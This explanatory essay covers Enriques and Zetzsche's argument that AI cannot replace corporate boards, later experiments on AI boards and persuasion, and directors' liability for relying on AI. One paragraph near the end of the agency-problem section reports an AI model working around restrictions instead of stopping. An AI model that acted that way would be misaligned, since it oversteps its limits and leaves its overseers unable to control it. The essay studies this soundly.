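# Luca Enriques on artificial intelligence, corporate boards and directors' duties

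## What boards do and why some scholars expect machines to replace them

Luca Enriques is a professor of business law at Bocconi University in Milan. According to his *Curriculum vitae*, he was also professor of corporate law at Oxford from 2014 to 2025 and spent five years as a commissioner of Consob, the Italian securities regulator. His main contribution to the debate on artificial intelligence is *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020), written with Dirk Zetzsche, a professor of financial law at the University of Luxembourg. They argue that software will help company boards a good deal but will not make them redundant, because whoever chooses and controls the software can make it serve their own interests.

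### The agency problem and the work of a board

The article opens with Wells Fargo, the American bank that admitted opening about 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without its customers' knowledge. The false accounts fed into the bank's quarterly earnings and lifted its share price. By late 2019 the scandal had cost Wells Fargo more than $4.5 billion. It also led to a dozen congressional hearings and a cap on the bank's assets, and three chief executives left within three years.

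Corporate lawyers treat cases like this as examples of the agency problem. Shareholders leave managers to run the company, and the managers may serve their own interests instead. Shareholders in a large listed company are badly placed to stop this. There may be many thousands of them, each with a small stake, so anyone who spends a week studying the accounts does all the work for a small part of the benefit. They also know far less than the managers do. Traditionally, a dissatisfied shareholder could do little except sell their shares.

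The board exists partly to fill that gap. Delaware's corporation statute, the most important in the United States, puts a company's business under the direction of its board, but Enriques and Zetzsche point out that in practice boards mostly monitor managers rather than manage companies themselves. When a company's shares lag behind those of its competitors, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the managers are incompetent, unlucky, or following a good plan that the market does not yet understand. Directors have a better chance because they can compare the share price with inside information. They also have reasons to act, since their reputations are at stake and companies increasingly pay them in stock options. If necessary, they replace the chief executive.

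Monitoring includes reviewing strategy, which directors do mainly by responding to managers' proposals rather than writing their own, since outside directors know less than managers do. Directors also oversee the systems for managing risk and complying with the law, which should detect a scheme like the one at Wells Fargo. And they handle the matters on which managers' interests conflict most directly with the company's, especially managers' pay and transactions between a manager and the company.

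Boards also mediate. Pension funds and asset managers now hold much of the stock that scattered individuals once held, and they have pushed to talk directly to non-executive directors, so shareholders no longer hear only from management. Enriques and Zetzsche cite a McKinsey survey in which boards spent 9% of their meeting time on shareholders and other stakeholders in 2017, up from nothing in 2013. Besides passing on information, Enriques and Zetzsche write in their March 2020 draft, directors may have to persuade shareholders to back something that seems to go against their preferences, often over several rounds of negotiation. Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout had given mediation a wider sense in 1999, when they described the board as a body that balances the partly conflicting claims of everyone with a stake in the firm.

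### CorpTech

Some people suggest that technology might solve the agency problem where law, codes of good practice and market pressure have not. Enriques and Zetzsche coined the word CorpTech for the technologies these people have in mind, namely AI, machine learning, big data analytics, distributed ledgers and smart contracts, when a company uses them to govern itself. The term covers tools for setting executive pay, finding candidates for top jobs, running shareholder votes, managing risk, checking compliance and supporting board meetings, but not software for sales, research or production.

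The authors admit that this boundary is blurry. The Wells Fargo fraud began in the retail sales department, so a CorpTech tool could have caught it only with access to data from the sales side.

The products Enriques and Zetzsche found on the market were modest. Northern Trust, a US bank, had worked with IBM on a system that uses biometric data from the devices people carry to record who attends a board meeting, then turns the record into standardized minutes. A company called Equilar sold scores that compare an executive's pay and performance with those of executives at similar firms. Some scholars had proposed setting pay through smart contracts, which are programs that automatically carry out an agreement's terms, but Enriques and Zetzsche knew of no public evidence that anyone had built such a contract.

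### The case for replacing boards

Some scholars predicted much more than the products could do. Enriques and Zetzsche call scholars "tech proponents" if they expect technology to remove old governance problems or the need for boards.

David Yermack, a financial economist at New York University, made the case from transparency in 2017. He expects companies to post their ordinary business transactions voluntarily on a public blockchain. A blockchain is a form of distributed ledger, a database that many computers hold in common, with a time stamp linking each batch of entries to the ones before and after. Falsifying it is hard because an intruder has to corrupt many copies at once. If breaking into one server takes effort *e*, the authors reckon, breaking into *n* linked servers takes *n* × *e*. (The sum is rough, since in many such systems control of a majority is enough, but the direction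 is right.)

If the transactions were public, anyone could add them up into an income statement and a balance sheet on any day. Investors would not have to wait for quarterly accounts or trust the auditors who check them. Managers would find it harder to manipulate earnings, to make deals with the company that favour themselves, or to backdate stock options, which means picking the grant date afterwards so that the options are worth more. This is a serious argument because shareholders need a board to monitor managers only as long as they cannot easily do it themselves.

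Yermack's reasoning also applies to mediation. A ledger could show who owns which shares and make them cheaper to trade, and an unhappy investor who can sell easily has less need for a board to broker a compromise. Voting on a ledger would also be quick and cheap. Anne Lafarre and Christoph Van der Elst, who study shareholder meetings, think these changes could justify a new division of power between shareholders and the board. But Yermack also notes that real-time disclosure would discourage managers from legally trading their own company's shares, and that companies might then have to pay them more to compensate.

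Assaf Hamdani, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, and three co-authors suggest that algorithms "may become better on average at making governance decisions than individuals" (Hamdani, Hashai et al., 2018), because they process more information, are free of human biases and have no personal interests, such as stock options or hopes of a seat on another board. Human directors would still choose the algorithms but would otherwise turn to strategic advice, so boards would have more business people and fewer accountants. Enriques and Zetzsche build their reply on the directors' remaining task of choosing the algorithms.

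Some early evidence supported the tech proponents. Isil Erel, Léa Stern, Chenhao Tan and Michael Weisbach used algorithms to predict how well directors would perform, as measured by shareholder votes and the firm's returns and profitability. They tested the predictions on cases outside the training data and concluded that machine learning could help firms improve their governance. Their study was about choosing directors, which is a much narrower task than doing a director's job.

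Software might also improve human boards. Directors are often reluctant to dissent in front of colleagues, and a program that presents unwelcome but well-founded views could help them overcome that reluctance. Enriques and Zetzsche list this among the possible benefits of CorpTech.

In 2019, Mark Fenwick and Erik Vermeulen predicted that firms would face "radical cognitive and normative uncertainty", meaning roughly that directors would become less sure of what is going to happen and which standards apply. On this view, people may become less fit for the job than machines. People may also become less willing to take it, because a director's reputation is at risk when a self-learning system fails, even if the director could not review it.

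Chief executives seem receptive to the idea. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, an article from the business school INSEAD, cites a poll of 500 chief executives in which 94% thought AI could give better advice than at least one of their directors. A chief executive who thought only one director was weak could agree with that. Chief executives may also be biased, since directors are supposed to monitor them.

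### Software with a seat on the board

In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL (Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences) to its board. VITAL examined start-ups the firm was considering backing, to identify overhyped ones before the firm paid too much. Enriques and Zetzsche call this a "(sort of) board position" and think that describing such programs as board members may be only a publicity stunt. They group Alicia T, an AI "executive" at the Finnish software company Tieto, with VITAL. According to the INSEAD article, Kazakhstan's national wealth fund went further in October 2025 and appointed an AI system called SKAI as a voting director.

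A company could not do that under Delaware or UK law. Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every director to be human. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one human director, and any other director must be a person under the law, which a program is not.

Scholars have discussed changing these rules. Sergio Gramitto Ricci, who opposes legal personality for algorithms, has suggested the Roman law on slaves as a model for dealing with AI in the boardroom.

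### The tech nirvana fallacy

Enriques and Zetzsche think the tech proponents commit a "tech nirvana fallacy" by comparing failure-prone humans with perfect machines. The idea goes back to the economist Harold Demsetz, who in 1969 criticized the "nirvana approach", which compares an existing, imperfect arrangement with an unattainable ideal. Legal scholars later used the phrase "nirvana fallacy", which Demsetz did not coin, for comparisons of real markets with flawless regulation.

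Demsetz thought the approach invited three mistakes, which he named "the grass is always greener", "the free lunch" and "the people could be different". All three apply readily to the debate about boards. The first is to list the failings of human directors and assume that machines would do better. The second is to ignore the cost of building the software and finding good data for it. The third is to expect conflicts of interest to vanish, which assumes that the people who buy and configure the software will be different from today's managers. Enriques and Zetzsche attack this last assumption hardest.

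Still, showing that a comparison between human and machine boards is unfair does not settle which would do better in a fair one, as the authors accept. Their benchmark for technology is "not perfection but human parity", and they grant that algorithmic boards would be justified if software could fill the gaps in a company's arrangements better than human boards do. The March 2020 draft had used a stricter test, comparing a machine board with a human board that has CorpTech to help it. That is probably more realistic, since a company able to buy an algorithmic board could also buy the tools for its directors.

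It is less clear that all the tech proponents committed the fallacy. Hamdani and colleagues wrote "better on average", which is a comparative claim. They are more open to the charge where they treat algorithms as inherently free of biases and side interests.

### How the argument developed

*Putting technology to good use for society* (2018), a precursor to the article, considered how corporate, competition and tax law can encourage innovation while easing its effects on society. John Armour and Enriques wrote it with Ariel Ezrachi and John Vella for a British Academy project on the future of the corporation. In a line that anticipates the article's argument, they predicted that the incentives of the people who design a firm's internal monitoring systems would matter even more than before. Hamdani's paper came out in the same volume of the academy's journal.

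Enriques and Zetzsche released their own working paper in May 2019. That first draft opens with 1MDB instead of Wells Fargo. At least $4 billion disappeared from 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund, after Goldman Sachs bankers had bribed officials to win its bond business. The draft also uses "tech nirvana fallacy" to mean the prediction that technology will dominate corporate governance and replace the board. By March 2020 the phrase meant the faulty comparison behind that prediction, which is the better usage because a prediction can rest on a fallacy and still come true. Enriques and Zetzsche also toned down the view they were attacking. In the March draft, tech proponents expect CorpTech to solve "all corporate governance problems", but in the version the Hastings Law Journal published that November, they expect it to solve "a number of" them.

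The authors are less firm about the distant future than their title suggests. The published article makes an exception for breakthroughs that displace human judgment in companies entirely. In a summary for a Columbia Law School blog, *Corporate Technologies and the Fallacy of Tech Nirvana* (2020), they remark that people "will have more pressing issues to worry about than corporate governance" by the time they give up control of companies to machines. Enriques conceded more in an article he wrote alone for the magazine Financier Worldwide, *Time for boards to take control of tech governance* (2019). He described the prediction that algorithms would relieve boards of much of their monitoring and wrote that this "may well be the trajectory" in the long run, though it would take time.

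Enriques does not seem to have returned to the subject. His posts on the CLS Blue Sky Blog between May 2020 and August 2026 cover topics including takeovers, climate disclosure, venture capital and prediction markets, but none of their titles concerns AI and boards. The selected publications in his *Curriculum vitae* include nothing later on the topic. No later statement restating or revising his view has come to light, so this report relies on the texts of 2019 and 2020, although the software available when he and Zetzsche wrote them is now several generations old.

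## Why Enriques and Zetzsche think a board cannot be automated away

Enriques and Zetzsche think software is bad at judgment, ethics and negotiation, which make up much of a director's job. They also argue that even excellent software will serve whoever chooses it and directs its design. Their claims about what software can do date from 2020 and could become outdated as it improves, but their claim about who controls it could hold however good it gets.

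### Predictions from past data

A machine learning program finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions. To build one that detects securities fraud, developers give it cases that people have labelled as fraud. The program looks for features those cases share and flags new cases that have them. What it learns depends on the examples and on how well people labelled them.

Enriques and Zetzsche take their main example from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. About half a million emails from some 150 Enron employees, mostly senior managers, are online, and developers have often trained compliance software on them. Enron was an odd company even by the standards of its time, and the collection lacks attachments and some of the text, so software trained on it will probably do poorly at an ordinary firm. A company can use its own records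 instead, but small firms have too few, and large ones may not want to hand valuable data to a developer who could become a competitor.

Algorithms can also be biased without anyone intending it. Enriques and Zetzsche cite a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker in which an algorithm meant to be gender-neutral showed advertisements for science and technology to more men than women because advertising to women cost more.

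Enriques and Zetzsche concede that better tools and larger datasets may fix these problems. Their deeper objection is that data describe the past. Decisions such as whether to enter a new market or keep the chief executive depend on future events, and people change their behaviour as circumstances change. They write that AI can support such decisions, but in the end "something very human is required: judgment".

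There was some evidence for this as recently as 2024. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes a simulated car industry in which AI models beat human players on profit and market share but faltered when events were unpredictable.

Forecasting contests are a more direct test, because the outcomes cannot yet be in anyone's data. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. Their lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. Equally good teams would show a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still beat every bot that summer, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the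 season before.

So learning from the past is much less of a handicap than Enriques and Zetzsche supposed. But choosing a chief executive is a different task from forecasting. A forecasting question eventually gets a clear answer, whereas a board that dismisses its chief executive never learns how the company would have done under the old one. The board also has to think of the alternatives and decide what counts as doing well. A good forecast that profits will fall helps with these decisions but isn't enough to settle them.

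### Ethics, law and incomplete contracts

Enriques and Zetzsche call training machines in ethics "an impossible challenge", because ethical norms are vague and people often cannot explain their own value judgments. To show that mistakes can be expensive, they cite a day in 2018 when Facebook's shares fell 9%, a loss of $36 billion, over its relationship with a firm that did political opposition research.

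Enriques and Zetzsche make a similar point about law. Suppose a compliance system reports that an employee has broken a rule. The right response depends on the circumstances, and even closely similar cases may call for different treatment. Sometimes the company should not impose a formal penalty at all. In their view, a program that answers yes or no cannot decide how to respond. They think using probabilities instead would not help, because nobody can code the relevant factors without knowing in advance what they are.

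This objection works against software that follows rules someone has written down. Language models do not need anyone to list the relevant factors, and they can discuss a borderline case in ordinary language much as a lawyer would. Their answers may be poor, but they can still try to apply a vague rule.

Enriques and Zetzsche's argument from incomplete contracts is harder to dismiss. Legal scholars often describe a company as a bundle of contracts among shareholders, managers, employees and others. These contracts don't cover every possibility, partly because that would cost too much and partly because it would leave everyone too little flexibility. When something unforeseen happens, somebody has to decide what to do. Enriques and Zetzsche say the board's task is to "continue writing chapters of the corporate contract". A machine could make that task unnecessary only by predicting everything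 that will ever happen to the company.

That is a good argument against a program that settles everything in advance, such as a smart contract, but not against software that makes decisions as they come up, which is all a human board does. Enriques and Zetzsche recognise this and answer that humans will long remain better at complicated dealings with other humans. After its false accounts came to light, Wells Fargo had to lobby, appear before congressional committees and defend its culture in public, and Enriques and Zetzsche consider none of this suitable for automation.

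An experiment at INSEAD and the Wharton School has since compared human and AI boards. Valery Yakubovich, Stanislav Shekshnia and two colleagues published the results in November 2025 in *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* According to *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026), six boards of human executives and one board of chatbots worked through the same agenda and business case. Independent experts and AI assessors then rated them on eight points, including the quality of their decisions, their use of facts and the performance of the chair.

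The AI board did better on almost everything. The human boards went back and forth over the options, and some of their members had evidently not paid much attention to the papers. The AI board quoted figures from the documents, reconciled the ones that disagreed, and attached conditions and next steps to its decisions. It was weak on the informal and cultural side of governance, including building trust. The researchers concluded that AI boards would not replace human ones but could already help them rehearse discussions and find blind spots.

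The experiment tested one AI board on one case, so its evidence is limited. Some of the assessors were also AI systems and may have been biased toward the AI board's style. The assessors rated a discussion, so their ratings don't show whether the decisions would have worked. Still, the experiment weakens the claim that software cannot weigh up an open-ended business problem. It doesn't test the claim about power, because the researchers gave every board the same papers, whereas real directors get most of their papers from the managers they are supposed to monitor.

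### Mediation and persuasion

Enriques and Zetzsche write that when a board mediates between shareholders and managers, the two sides rarely reveal what they want. At the start of a dispute, people demand the maximum, make side demands to hide their real aims, or keep quiet. Directors spend a lot of time talking to both sides to learn which interests matter most and where a compromise might lie. Software is good at balancing interests that are known, but here it has no reliable data on them, and they shift as the talks go on. Enriques and Zetzsche call AI predictions in such a setting "random".

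That was a reasonable view in 2020. Automated systems could decide simple matters such as insurance claims, and Google's assistant could book a haircut. Enriques and Zetzsche expected progress, but they cited a forecast by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that machines would not match human social intelligence for "the next decade or two".

The ability to persuade, at least, has come sooner. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and earned more the better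 they did relative to the AI. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. Before the second experiment, 43 of the debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the same AI, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about a neutral topic, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

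The AI seems to have won by supplying more information, faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Among people who rated the policies again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

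A director who tries to win shareholders' support for an unpopular plan is doing something similar, so these results count against Enriques and Zetzsche's view that such persuasion needs a human. They are weaker evidence about the rest of mediation, because the AI had a fixed position to argue and did not have to discover what the other person secretly wanted or propose a compromise. The participants were also strangers to it, whereas directors and large shareholders may deal with each other for years. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators might do better than the people they tested. Those people had great difficulty telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and a pension fund with its own analysts should be harder to fool.

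### Why agency problems cannot be "coded away"

Even if software became good enough to do all of this, Enriques and Zetzsche would still object, because somebody has to choose the software, decide what it is for and control the data it uses. In most companies that is management, since the head of information technology usually reports to the chief executive or the finance chief. Developers know that managers are their customers and will build what managers like.

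Enriques and Zetzsche's main example is executive pay. If a company buys a program to design its chief executive's pay, someone has to specify which companies to use for comparison, what kind of performance to reward and over how many years. A chief executive with influence over those choices could have the company compared with larger ones that pay more, and could favour targets that the company was going to meet anyway. Even if the program calculated perfectly and nobody tampered with its code, it might then recommend a package that is excellent for the chief executive and poor for shareholders. In Enriques and Zetzsche's view, such a tool is perfect only at serving the people who control the process.

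An independent pay committee does not fully solve this. A good package depends on the company's plans and prospects, which managers know best, so the committee needs their help to set up the program. Enriques and Zetzsche claim that if the present system of consultants and committees is flawed, an algorithm will reproduce its flaws. They do not claim that chief executives are overpaid, which scholars dispute.

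Enriques and Zetzsche say agency problems "cannot be coded away" because they arise from the interests of the people in charge, which better calculation does not change. If independent directors control the software, however, they expect it to improve monitoring by giving directors better facts and catching more violations. Their argument directly supports not letting managers choose the software. It also supports human boards because they see nobody better to make that choice.

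Enriques and Zetzsche offer no data on how often managers manipulate governance software for their own benefit. The persuasion experiments fit their account in one respect, because the AI argued for the positions the researchers gave it. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build AI models could also gain influence by deciding what their models will and will not argue for. A developer that sells the same general-purpose model to everyone has less reason to please any one customer's managers, though those managers can still write the model's instructions and choose its data.

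Managers may gain power even from unbiased software. Ferreira and Li (2026) reach that conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* from a mathematical model, without data. In the model, a chief executive faces a problem of difficulty *x* and can solve it alone if *x* is no greater than her knowledge, *z*. Both are random numbers between 0 and 1, so she succeeds alone half the time. When she is stuck, she can ask the board for help, but asking suggests she is not very able, and the board may replace her.

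AI lets a chief executive ask for help in private and at almost no cost. For example, an AI that can solve the easier half of all problems can solve a quarter of the problems she cannot solve herself. The better the AI, the less she tells the board. The controlling shareholders respond by choosing a friendlier board, which is less likely to dismiss her, so that she will keep sharing information. Giving the board AI as well weakens this effect but does not reverse it, unless AI helps directors considerably more than it helps chief executives.

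In the model the chief executive's pay falls, because she accepts less in return for a safer job. This differs from the pay example because Ferreira and Li assume that shareholders set her pay, while Enriques and Zetzsche are worried about companies where managers influence it. *AI and Corporate Governance*, a working paper from INSEAD, is more hopeful, arguing that AI could narrow the information gap between directors and managers and so let boards finally do their job properly. If Ferreira and Li are right, giving directors and managers the same tools will not be enough to achieve that.

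Enriques and Zetzsche also assume that software has no agenda of its own. This is less certain now that Anthropic has reported cases in which its AI worked around restrictions instead of stopping (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, October 2026). If software can act against the wishes of everyone in the company, whoever chooses it does not necessarily control it, and a board would have to monitor the software as well as the managers.

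### Could shareholders do the monitoring themselves?

Tech proponents expect shareholders to need boards less once accounts are public and voting is cheap. Enriques and Zetzsche doubt that companies will ever be so open, because companies make money partly by keeping secrets. Apple refused to publish sales figures for its watch, though investors wanted them. Its chief executive argued that the figures could help competitors, a concern that better technology does not remove.

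Even with full information, not every shareholder would have a reason to use it. Index funds hold much the same shares and compete mainly on fees. If one fund pays to work out how to vote, and its vote makes a company more valuable, rival funds benefit too without having paid. An algorithm that recommended votes could bring the cost close to zero, but Enriques and Zetzsche thought few funds would pay to develop one. They expected Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, the two firms that dominate the sale of voting advice, to develop it instead. Many people already criticize those firms for applying the same checklist to every company. The cost of development matters less now that a fund can have an existing language model read a company's voting papers, but the fund still gains little from working out the right vote.

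Activist investors are different, because they hold a large stake in one company and profit if they can change it. For them a campaign makes sense when

*R* − (*I* + *T* + *E*) > 0,

where *R* is the return, *I* the cost of information, *T* the cost of trading and *E* the cost of engaging with the company. Tech proponents expect *R* to fall, since an investor has less of an edge when everyone knows more. Enriques and Zetzsche reply that *I* and *T* should fall too. They expect no meaningful fall in *E*, because engagement consists mostly of dealing with people.

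Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activist campaign returns 10 and costs 8 in information and trading and 1 in engagement, for a profit of 10 − (8 + 1) = 1. If technology cuts the return to 7 and the cost of information and trading to 3, the profit rises to 7 − (3 + 1) = 3, because costs have fallen by more than returns. If the cost of information and trading fell only to 6, the profit would drop to 7 − (6 + 1) = 0. Enriques and Zetzsche therefore claim only that activism may grow, and that boards would then have more mediating to do.

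The persuasion experiments suggest that *E* could also fall, at least for the part of a campaign spent writing to other shareholders. By the authors' reasoning, that would create even more work for mediators, though it would also make it less obvious that they must be human.

Enriques and Zetzsche think that management should not be the mediator. A chief executive will respond lukewarmly to shareholders who want to replace the chief executive or sell the company, but an independent director might listen. Shareholders may also say less if they fear that managers will use their views against them, and the company then has less to pass on to the others.

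Enriques and Zetzsche accept that in the distant future CorpTech may control managers better than humans can. This is in tension with their claim about power, because a machine that controls managers well is of little use if the managers, who still run the company, can replace it with another machine.

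## Directors' duties and liability when they rely on AI

Boards already take advice from lawyers, accountants and risk specialists before reaching their own conclusions. Enriques and Zetzsche expect boards to use AI in the same way, to learn about options and opportunities, while directors still make the decisions. Directors will also remain accountable for those decisions in court, so it matters how far the law lets them rely on AI.

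### How managers can steer a board through its software

Enriques and Zetzsche argue that directors will keep depending on managers for information as long as managers control the code, data sources and algorithms behind the reports the board receives. Managers can mislead a board by giving the software more or less data than it needs, and directors will find this increasingly hard to detect.

Enriques and Zetzsche also worry that directors may trust AI too much. Good directors know that the chief executive has interests of their own, and have learned to question whether board papers are complete. They may ask fewer questions when the same information comes from a machine that seems objective. Enriques and Zetzsche warn that directors could become "executives' puppets without the slightest suspicion of being manipulated", and think this danger may be greater with AI tools than without them.

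Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated results even when one knows, or should know, that they may be wrong. Picciau (2022), in *Intelligenza artificiale, scelte gestorie e organizzazione delle società per azioni*, applies the idea to Italian boards. She adds that people often cannot repeat an analysis of a very large dataset, so a director who doubts the result has little basis for rejecting it. VITAL, the program at the Hong Kong venture capital firm, is an early example of such deference and in practice had a veto. According to Picciau, it was never legally a director, but the human directors intended to make no investment that it did not support.

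Enriques and Zetzsche offer no evidence that directors trust software more than they trust a chief executive. Software could also make directors more sceptical, since it can check managers' papers for contradictions, as the AI board in the INSEAD experiment did. But directors who run those papers through a second program are still relying on information from managers.

The article's proposals concern competition, board committees, regulation and disclosure. It does not specify when directors should be liable for relying on AI, or offer a full theory of liability.

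### The duty of care and the business judgment rule

Directors owe their company a duty of care. In Italy, the Civil Code requires them to act with the diligence that their position demands and to inform themselves before they decide. Picciau takes this to mean that directors who use an AI system must be able to understand its purpose, the consequences of using it and its limits. They don't all have to be engineers, and can get help from a colleague, the company's staff or an outside expert. But a board that merely takes note of the system's recommendation has not fulfilled its duty.

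Under the business judgment rule, a court does not ask whether a decision was a good one, even if it turned out badly, as long as the directors had no conflict of interest, informed themselves and followed a rational process. Directors lost this protection in a famous Delaware case, Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985). The board of Trans Union had agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting, without a valuation study. The price was well above the market price, but the court held that the directors had not informed themselves. Delaware soon allowed companies to excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, so such cases now rarely cost directors money there.

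One reason for the rule is hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A judge reviewing a failed project already knows that it failed, so the warnings in the file will look more important than they did at the time. If directors expected courts to judge them this way, they would turn down risky projects that were worth trying.

Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert, provided the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence. The statute uses the word "person", so it does not obviously cover a program. It does cover reports from the company's own officers, and much AI advice will probably reach the board in such reports. This would be an awkward result if Enriques and Zetzsche are right about managers, because directors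 would be most clearly protected when the advice came through the people they are supposed to monitor.

### Enriques's chapter on hindsight

Enriques dealt with liability separately, in a five-page chapter for Ugo Ruffolo's 2020 edited collection, *Intelligenza artificiale. Il diritto, i diritti, l'etica*. The chapter's title translates as "Directors' liability and the role of algorithms: brief notes on hindsight 4.0", though an earlier citation has "hindsight 2.0". In one section heading, Enriques asks whether the law is moving towards a duty to consult algorithms, but the Italian scholars who cite the chapter do so for narrower points and do not report his answer.

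In a 2020 article in the Italian law journal Persona e Mercato, Maria Lillà Montagnani cites Enriques on companies that use data analytics to trace the events behind a decision that harmed them. She adds that such analysis could help establish whether directors culpably ignored facts that would have led them to a very different result.

Such a reconstruction could help or hurt directors. A complete record of what the board saw, and when, is good evidence against a judge's exaggerated sense of how obvious the trouble was. But software that searches millions of old documents for signs of trouble after the fact will nearly always find some. It will make hindsight bias worse unless it also reports the signs that pointed the other way.

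Picciau cites the chapter on the danger that boards will simply follow an algorithm's recommendations. This is close to the warning in the 2020 article. She also cites it, in passing, on the risk that different firms' algorithms will behave alike, for instance in their investment decisions.

She illustrates this risk with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 on the American markets. An investment fund used a program to sell a large number of share futures. The program set its pace at 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute and ignored price. High-frequency traders' programs bought at first and then began to sell. That raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Some of the main indices fell by about 9% within minutes before recovering most of the loss. The fund's program sold everything in 20 minutes, whereas a sale of similar size in the previous year, by traders and algorithms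 that considered price and time, had taken more than five hours.

A board that followed its software's recommendation may want to defend the decision by pointing out that its competitors did the same. That defence is weaker if the companies all used the same program, because their agreement is then hardly independent evidence that the decision was careful.

### A failed acquisition

Suppose a board is considering buying a competitor. The company's AI system has analysed the target's contracts and accounts and estimates a 30% chance of failure. The board approves the purchase anyway. Two years later, the company has lost most of its money and the directors are in court.

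There is no known ruling on directors' reliance on AI, so a court would have to start from the general rules. Picciau thinks these need little change. In her view, an AI recommendation is one piece of information among others, and the business judgment rule covers strategic decisions that directors make with AI's help. A board may therefore reject the system's advice, as it may reject a banker's.

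The warning in this example was not even a reason to refuse. Say that success would have earned the company €100 million and failure would cost it €100 million. The expected gain was then

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = €40 million.

If ten boards approved acquisitions like this one and the estimate was right, about three of those deals would fail. Courts would hear about those three, because shareholders seldom sue over a profitable acquisition. Each judge would see a warning that came true, but not the seven deals that succeeded despite the same warning.

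The court should therefore ask whether the directors read the warning, discussed it and found out what it was based on. They might have had good reasons to go ahead. For instance, the system might have learned from mergers in a different industry, or the directors might have already negotiated a lower price to allow for the risk. Picciau recommends that boards record such reasons, since a decision that looks arbitrary can lose the protection of the rule. If the minutes do not mention the warning, the directors will struggle to show that they considered it.

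The court would also examine how the company had used the system. On Picciau's account, the use of AI does not free directors from liability but shifts the inquiry to these matters:

- whether the program, and the people who developed it, suited what the company needed to know
- whether its goals and criteria fitted that need
- whether the company used it correctly
- whether it had adequate data
- whether anyone supervised the decisions and their effects.

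How closely a court can check the system's answer itself depends on the task. If the system only added up the savings from merging two sales departments, an accountant can redo the sum. If it found a pattern in millions of documents, there may be no human result to compare it with. Picciau would then have the court look mainly at the choice of data and at what the directors knew, or could have known, about how the program worked.

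Sometimes a board cannot find out enough about a program because it changes as it learns or its supplier keeps the code secret. The company can still test how the program responds to different inputs. If that is not enough for a proper assessment, Picciau says, the board must not give the recommendation decisive weight and has to justify its decision on other grounds. This rule would help directors who overrode an unexplained warning, but it would not excuse them for ignoring one. If the system flags a contract clause, for example, a lawyer can read the clause without knowing how the system found it.

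Suppose that the chief executive, who badly wanted the deal, had staff who left the target's pending lawsuits out of the files. The system then reports a 10% chance of failure, and the board approves. Enriques and Zetzsche fear this kind of manipulation. Picciau proposes telling the board who chose the program and the data, by what criteria, and whether those people had an interest in the outcome. She compares this with the disclosures that Italian law already requires when a director has a personal interest in a transaction. Directors who had asked for this information would be in a much better position than those who saw only the 10% figure, even if the staff had lied to them. The proposal also gives legal form to Enriques and Zetzsche's point about interests built into software, since their article does not say what directors must do to avoid liability.

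The case is different if the board never consulted an AI system. Picciau treats the choice whether to use AI as a business decision in its own right, because the software can be expensive and bring new risks, and what suits a large bank may not suit a small manufacturer. The business judgment rule should therefore cover the choice, although the board should document its reasons.

Abriani and Schneider (2025) are less protective of directors, suggesting that courts may in some contexts review a company's failure to use such tools, especially if the company is technologically complex or depends heavily on data. They base this on directors' duty to give the company an adequate organisation, which Morelli (2026) discusses alongside Italy's new AI law. Italian scholars disagree about whether the business judgment rule covers organisational choices, though Picciau cites two Rome judgments, from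 2019 and 2020, as signs that courts may accept that it does. A claimant who called the missing AI check an organisational failure might therefore have a better chance of success than one who called it a bad business decision.

Such a claimant should also have to show that AI would have made a difference. If a current model spots the problem in the old files within seconds, that is weak evidence of what the board could have learned with the tools available at the time. The model's training data may also include accounts of the failed deal, which would give it the benefit of hindsight.

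### How far other scholars go

Katja Langenbucher, a German company lawyer, argues that directors must take responsibility for the decisions they make with AI, but that the law does not bar them from using a system whose workings they cannot see. Enriques and Zetzsche also leave the final conclusion to the board. They warn about software that directors cannot question, but do not say whether directors may lawfully use it. In the acquisition case, Langenbucher's view would presumably protect a board that seriously considered an opaque system's warning and then made its own decision.

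Geneviève Helleringer and Florian Möslein argued in 2025 for a heightened duty to be informed when a board uses AI. Enriques and Zetzsche had feared that directors would ask a machine too few questions, but their 2020 article does not turn that concern into a legal standard. The duty would help most where managers had tampered with the files, because directors would have to ask where the data came from. It could also lead some boards to avoid AI, if directors who consult it face a stricter duty than those who do not and the law does not penalize failing to consult it.

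In 2026, Montagnani and Maria Lucia Passador proposed that courts defer to directors only where AI supports human judgment. Enriques and Zetzsche make a similar distinction between supporting and replacing human judgment, but mainly because they doubt that software can do a director's job. Under Montagnani and Passador's proposal, directors who let AI replace their judgment would lose the court's deference however good the software was. A board that followed VITAL's rule of never investing without the program's approval might therefore lose deference even if the program had a better record than the directors.

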